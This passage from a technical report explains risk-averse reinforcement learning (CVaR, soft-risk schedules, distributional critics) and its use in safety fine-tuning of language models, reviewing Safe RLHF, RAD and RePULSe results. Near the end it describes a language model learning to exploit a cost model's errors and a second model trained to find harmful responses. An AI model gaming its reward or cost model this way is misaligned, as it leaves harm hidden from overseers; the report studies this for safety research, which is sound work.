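The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, solves the adversary's problem for that batch, and uses the solution to weight the episodes. For a spectral measure, sorting the costs is enough to solve the problem, while other measures may need a small convex program. For nested measures, the adversary has a new problem to solve in every state, so Tamar, Chow and colleagues add a critic.

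The entropic measure isn't coherent, but its gradient is easy to derive directly. Each episode gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta Z}$, so none is discarded. In a batch of ten from policy B with one accident and $\beta = 0.1$, the accident gets 45% of the total weight, the same probability the adversary gave it earlier. If the accident cost 200 instead of 20, it would get almost all of the weight, and the other episodes would count for about as little as those CVaR discards.

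### A policy that never learns from its successes

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that risk-averse training can fail because only the bad episodes count, which is the "blindness to success" mentioned earlier. They prove that under certain conditions this blindness creates a barrier that gradient steps can't cross.

Suppose a delivery robot has just begun to learn. When it tries to deliver a parcel, it succeeds half of the time at no cost and otherwise gets stuck, at a cost of 20. Staying in the depot always has a cost of 15. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth of attempts are all failures, so trying has a CVaR of 20, compared with 15 for staying, and the gradient pushes the robot to stay.

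With practice, the robot might fail only 5% of the time, and trying would have a CVaR of just 5. But the CVaR of trying stays at 20 until the failure rate drops below 20%, so the gradient is the same whether the robot succeeds in half of its attempts or in three quarters of them. An ordinary learner doesn't have this problem, because its average cost when it tries is 10, already below 15, and every success makes the actions that led to it more likely.

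Greenberg and colleagues use a schedule they call soft risk, which starts training at $\alpha = 1$ and gradually lowers it to the target. In the example, trying is better than staying as long as the failure rate is below three quarters of the current $\alpha$. The schedule therefore has to be slow enough for the robot to improve before $\alpha$ gets too low. A designer can check this during training by comparing the share of failed episodes with the current $\alpha$.

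A robot that starts training at $\alpha = 1$ would normally see difficult conditions only rarely. Greenberg and colleagues therefore add a sampler that learns which conditions produce bad outcomes and draws them more often. If one day in 100 is icy, about ten of a thousand ordinary episodes are icy, but the sampler might make half the episodes icy. Each icy episode then gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ to correct for the oversampling. The policy can then learn from its most successful attempts on ice. Greenberg and colleagues report better tail results in maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, including tasks where standard risk-averse training failed completely. The sampler requires control over the training conditions, so it suits simulators better than real streets.

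A designer can instead change the measure. A mixture of the mean and CVaR gives every episode some weight, so the gradient rewards each reduction in the robot's failure rate. But the robot may still choose the depot. With equal weights in the example, trying scores 15 at first, the same as staying, and a lower weight on the mean would make staying better. The mixture also stays in the objective to the end of training, whereas soft risk ends with the measure the designer wanted.

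### Critics that learn the whole distribution

A distributional critic learns from every step, without needing the episode's total. One common design stores a set of quantiles. To learn the 90th percentile, the critic raises its estimate by 0.9 units when the outcome is higher and lowers it by 0.1 units when the outcome is lower. These changes cancel out on average when 10% of outcomes are higher than the estimate.

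The outcome for each update is usually the cost of one step plus the critic's prediction for the next state. This lets the critic predict bad episodes it has never seen. Suppose a robot takes ten steps and makes a mistake at each with probability 0.1. Six or more mistakes happen in only about one episode in 6,800, but the critic can estimate that probability from ordinary single mistakes. If the disaster is one rare transition, the critic can't learn about it until some episode contains that transition.

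The number of quantiles limits how finely the critic can represent the tail. One of Tetteh and Fleming's critics has 32 evenly spaced quantiles. If each is at the midpoint of an equal share of outcomes, it represents about 3% of them, and the highest is at about the 98.4th percentile, so no quantile separately represents the worst 1%. Estimating CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ requires at least 100 evenly spaced quantiles, or a critic that can predict any requested quantile. Even then, the highest quantiles change slowly during training, because few outcomes exceed them.

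Along with a good critic, an algorithm needs the right rule for choosing actions. In Moghimi and Ku's actor-critic for static spectral measures, the critic's quantiles determine the concave function described earlier, and the actor maximises the expected value of that function.

Moghimi and Ku developed versions that learn by acting and versions that learn from a fixed dataset, and they report that both outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods. Their versions should have some advantage on any test that measures static risk, because methods that use a fixed $\alpha$ at every step optimize a different objective. The concave function comes from the critic's quantiles, so an error in the tail changes the objective as well as the predictions.

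### The measures compared

In this table, the enlarged state is the ordinary state together with the total so far, and the planning column refers to the total over an episode.

| Measure | Axioms | Exact planning method | Known complexity | Data needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | all six | ordinary recursion | polynomial | lowest |
| Mean plus variance | not monotone | linear programs on the enlarged state, approximate for a general limit | NP-hard | polynomial in the horizon for the repaired version, nested |
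| VaR | monetary, not convex | recursion over risk levels, or search over targets on the enlarged state | polynomial for one reachability reward or mean payoff; NP-hard for total cost | unstable when the probability of a bad outcome is close to α |
| CVaR, static | all six | search over thresholds on the enlarged state | polynomial for one reachability reward or mean payoff; NP-hard with many limits | up to 1/α² times the mean's |
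| Other spectral | all six | none that is both general and fast; alternating search can stall | no general result | grows with the weight on the worst outcomes |
| Entropic risk | convex, not positively homogeneous | ordinary recursion | polynomial | exponential in β times the horizon when nested |
| EVaR | coherent, not comonotone additive | entropic recursion for many values of β | polynomial for each β | high if rare outcomes are severe |
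| CVaR, nested | all six at each step | ordinary recursion | polynomial | up to 1/α² times the mean's, with more for long horizons |
| Worst case | all six | recursion against an adversary | polynomial | no finite number of samples is enough without a minimum probability |

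## Fine-tuning language models on tail risk

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response to a prompt. Adding a token to the text is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling of tokens. Several groups have recently fine-tuned language models to make their worst responses less harmful, and not only their average response.

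### Reward models and cost models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start by training the model on good example responses. Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

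$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

A difference of 2, for example, means a probability of 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$E[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, is the model before this last stage and $\eta$ is the weight on the KL divergence from it. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

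A single reward has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and people who compare responses on both at once can find the task confusing. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore asks about the two separately. One set of comparisons trains the reward model, and another trains a cost model $c(x,y)$ that scores harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the people also label each response safe or unsafe, and training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. The language model then maximises reward, still with the KL penalty, subject to

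$$E[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the methods described earlier, and the algorithm adjusts it using a moving average of recent costs.

This limit protects the tail even less than the expected-cost limits discussed earlier, because safe responses have negative costs and the bound of $d/\alpha$ on CVaR therefore doesn't apply. For example, nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

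Some successors to Safe RLHF keep its goal but change the procedure. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, while the paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off as the model generates text.

### One score per finished response

In Safe RLHF, both the reward and the cost are zero until the last token, apart from the KL penalty. This removes the main difficulty of planning with static CVaR. The exact method described earlier has to track the amount still needed to reach a threshold $b$, but that amount stays at $b$ if no reward arrives before the end. The KL penalty builds up, but it depends only on the text so far, which is already part of the model's input. For a fixed threshold, maximising CVaR is therefore ordinary RLHF with the final score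 $r$ replaced by $b - \max(b-r,0)/\alpha$.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Once the threshold is fixed, existing methods for steering the average cost also work for a mixture of the mean and CVaR. Finding the best threshold can still be hard, because the best achievable score, as a function of the threshold, can have several local optima, as in the two-state MDP. Liang and Yu add a quadratic penalty that leaves only one optimum.

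The shortage of tail data remains. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model happens to produce it. As the model improves, bad responses become rarer and training corrects them less often. Suppose one response in a million is disastrous. A training run with 80,000 responses has a 92% chance of never producing one, but a billion user queries will produce about a thousand.

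### Training on the worst responses in each batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to RLHF. Its algorithm generates a batch of responses, scores them, and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring share $\alpha$.

To avoid blindness to success, the algorithm adapts Greenberg and colleagues' soft-risk schedule, starting with the whole batch and gradually dropping the best responses. With batches of 100, $\alpha = 0.4$ and 100 updates, it might use all 100 responses for the first 30 updates, 73 at update 60, and 40 from update 95 onwards. Training also begins with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that good responses are common from the start.

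Their tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue comments and other web text without toxicity. They used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and trained each method with three random seeds. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Film reviews | Comments (Jigsaw) | Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) |
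|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvement over RLHF is large compared with the variation between seeds on the two toxicity tasks, but not on the film reviews. In a single run on the reviews with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the score rose from −1.51 with RLHF to −1.11. The risk-averse models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text, and this effect grew as $\alpha$ fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

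These scores average over the worst prompts, chosen by the prompt's own score, so they show how well a model handles difficult openings. They are not CVaRs of the model's responses, so a model that usually responds well to such openings but occasionally produces something terrible could still score well.

The risk-averse model also scored better than the RLHF model on average across all prompts, which is surprising because RLHF optimises that average. Perhaps the RLHF model was still improving when training stopped, or the risk-averse model moved further from the reference model. In either case, part of the gain may have come from more training on hard examples rather than from risk aversion.

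The film-review task is also a poor proxy for safety. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued by calling it fantastic. The continuation scores high for sentiment, but the resulting review makes little sense.

### One model for several risk levels

A medical assistant and a creative-writing tool may need different values of $\alpha$, and training a separate model for each is expensive. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt. During training, the algorithm draws prompts and values of $\alpha$ at random and generates several responses for each pair. A small network predicts the threshold for each pair and is trained much like the quantile critics described earlier.

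Making the model's parameters depend on $\alpha$ worked better than writing $\alpha$ into the prompt. Liu and colleagues' preferred version adds five sets of adjustments to some of the attention parameters, and a small network mixes these adjustments according to $\alpha$. This added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

They trained Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. On a task that scores harmfulness with a learned cost model, the average CVaRs over five seeds were as follows, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer:

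| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matches four separately trained ones, but so does the model trained only at $\alpha = 0.1$, with differences well within the standard deviations of about 0.2. On this task, a designer could use the most cautious model and never adjust $\alpha$, probably because the scores measure harm and not helpfulness, so caution doesn't lower them. Adjusting $\alpha$ looks more useful on film reviews, where the single model scored 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79,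 but the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Chaudhary and colleagues pool responses to different prompts and take the worst of the pool, whereas Liu and colleagues take the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and average over prompts. As with the patients in the earlier example, averaging separate CVaRs can hide concentrated harm. If a model always gives an equally harmful response to one prompt in five and harmless responses to the rest, Liu and colleagues' objective is no more cautious than an ordinary average. This is a serious weakness for safety, because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to harm.

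Liu and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\alpha$, and they warn that someone could choose a high value to make the model less careful. They recommend that high-stakes applications restrict users to a tested range and record the values chosen.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. They call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ when responses are sorted from the lowest cost to the highest, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the 90th percentile. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if

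$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Under this condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. Its mean, VaR, CVaR and spectral risk are therefore no higher than the reference model's, so the designer doesn't have to choose among these measures.

Many pairs of models can't be ranked in this way. Policy B from the earlier examples costs less than policy A in nine cases and more in the tenth, so neither dominates the other. RAD therefore uses a weaker requirement, that the total improvement across quantiles is at least some margin $\kappa$:

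$$I_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weights $w$ are the spectral weights described earlier, except that $q$ runs from best to worst. Let $D_w$ be the total deterioration, which is the same integral with the two models swapped. Any difference equals its positive part minus its negative part, so

$$\rho_w(Z_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \rho_w(Z_\pi) = I_w - D_w.$$

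The reduction in spectral risk is the improvement minus the deterioration, but the constraint covers only the improvement, so Chittepu and colleagues guarantee a reduction of $\kappa$ only if $D_w$ is zero. Suppose the reference model is policy A, whose cost is always 2, and the new model is policy B, whose cost is 0 in nine cases out of ten and 20 in the tenth. With CVaR weights at $\alpha = 0.2$, the improvement is $5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 1$ and the deterioration is $5 \times 0.1 \times 18 = 9$. The new model meets a required margin of 1 even though its CVaR is 10, compared with 2 for the reference model.

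The constraint also does little to correct such a tail. Where the new model is worse than the reference model, the measured improvement is zero and stays zero even if the new model gets slightly better. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges. A direct limit on the spectral risk would count even slight gains from the start.

To train the model, the algorithm samples responses, computes the quantiles of their costs and matches them with the reference model's quantiles. It treats the matching as an optimal transport problem, which means finding how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement of probability, and smooths the solution slightly so that it can compute gradients. Each response then gets a bonus that depends on which quantiles its cost falls below. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier sets the size of the bonus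 relative to the reward.

### What the dominance experiment found

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using the human comparisons of responses introduced in *BeaverTails* (2023). They trained RAD with seven sets of weights and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models throughout. They then used the cost model to classify each response to the test prompts as safe or unsafe. It classified 55% of responses as safe before safety training.

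They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each response with Safe RLHF's and pick the less harmful one or mark a tie.

| Method | Judged safe | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench: won / tied / lost against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | similar | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
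| RAD, VaR | 88% ± 10 | lower | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | lower | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | lower | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | similar | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | similar | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | similar | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds. The CVaR version used $\alpha = 0.1$ in this report's notation, which is 0.9 in the paper's notation.

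CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe responses. As expected, they led to a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost, and both differences were several times their standard deviations. VaR weights did poorly, which makes sense because they concentrate on a narrow band of quantiles around the 90th percentile and largely ignore the rest.

RAD with equal weights is a useful control because it changes the training algorithm without giving the tail extra weight. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the other versions' gains came from their weights. But there were only three seeds, and the standard deviation for equal weights was 5 points, so the gap between 92% and 97% is uncertain.

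The CVaR version's advantage on HarmBench was 3.7 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of either its wins (7.8) or its losses (6.6). The power version had the clearest advantage, at 9.7 points with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.7. The reward model scored it about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and scored the CVaR version as less helpful. A designer choosing from this table would probably prefer the power or exponential weights, which emphasize the tail without ignoring the rest of the distribution.

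### When the tail consists of the cost model's mistakes

The cost model used to train the RAD models also rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses safe. If it is wrong about some kind of response, the policy will learn to exploit the error and the test won't reveal it. This problem is worse for a tail measure than for a mean, because selecting the highest costs also selects the responses whose harm the cost model overestimates most.

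Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the cost model gives a high cost to only five of them. It also gives a high cost to 2% of the harmless responses, or about 20, for example because they mention drugs or weapons innocuously. Training on the worst 2.5% will then mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless topics, and will leave out the five harmful responses that the cost model missed. If the language model stops producing any of these 25 high-cost responses, the measured tail risk will disappear, but half of the real harm will remain.

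The same problem arose earlier with wrong bank records, but a language model can make it worse. Training doesn't change bank records, whereas it can teach the language model to produce more of the kinds of responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The KL penalty limits this shift but doesn't correct the cost model.

A cost model can correctly rank every pair of responses to the same prompt and still get the tail wrong. People only compare responses to the same prompt, so comparisons alone determine only the differences in cost between those responses. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. It also doesn't change which model has the lowest average cost, since every model's average rises by the same amount. But it can move all the responses to that prompt into the tail of the costs pooled across prompts. The safe and unsafe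 labels in Safe RLHF reduce this problem by fixing where zero is on the cost scale. Chittepu and colleagues say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, but also that they trained the cost model with the standard comparison objective, so it isn't clear whether they used the labels.

An independent judge helps check the cost model's scores. The CVaR version's advantage was much less clear when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses than when the cost model did, though the prompts also differed, so the cost model's errors may not be the only reason. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, as a second judge. On the harmfulness task, it rated their single model's responses better than those of the best of five fixed-level models in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on $\alpha$. These comparisons covered responses in general, so they don't confirm that the tail improved. They suggest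 a more direct test, in which people score several responses to each prompt and the researchers average the worst scores.

### Searching for bad responses

Zhao and colleagues address the shortage of tail data by training a second language model to find bad responses. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample responses with probabilities proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

which makes low-reward responses more common but still favours those that the main model is likely to produce. These are the same altered probabilities that the adversary chooses in the dual representation of entropic risk. Suppose a disastrous response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 below the rest. With $\beta = 1$, its altered probability is about 2%, so a sampler that matched this distribution would find it about once in 46 attempts.

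The second model learns to approximate this distribution and keeps adjusting as the main model changes. At each step, the main model gets an ordinary RLHF update on its own responses, plus an update that directly lowers the probability of the bad responses found.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term. Standard methods quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, with nearly the same average reward. The list of bad words was separate from the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward, so the evaluation didn't rely on that classifier.

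Larger tests used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low rewards, though for the smaller model this held only when bad responses were already rare. In a test on ten prompts, it also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that appends a misleading string to the prompt. The reward model again defined which responses were bad, so its mistakes could affect the results.

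RePULSe generates two sets of responses per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods. This worked when the KL penalty was high and training soon levelled off. With lower penalties, models trained by standard methods for twice as many updates performed much better. The second model may also have little to learn from if the main model almost never produces bad responses. The second model is itself trained to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

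### Fairness to the people who give feedback

These experiments apply risk measures to responses and prompts, but a designer could also apply them to the people whose preferences train the model. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer short ones. A single reward model fitted to all their comparisons will score detailed answers $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ higher, and training will push the language model towards giving everyone detailed answers.

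To protect the minority, the designer could train a separate reward model for each group and maximise the average reward of the least-served fifth of raters, which is CVaR across people at $\alpha = 0.2$. Gini welfare would also protect the minority, while still giving the majority some weight.

The scores would have to be comparable between groups, but comparisons between responses don't ensure this. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. One solution is to measure each group's gain over the reference model, which cancels the constant. But this treats the reference model as equally good for everyone, so a group it already served badly would get no extra protection. The designer would also have to decide whether a gain of 1 means the same to both groups, because the comparisons don't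 determine this.
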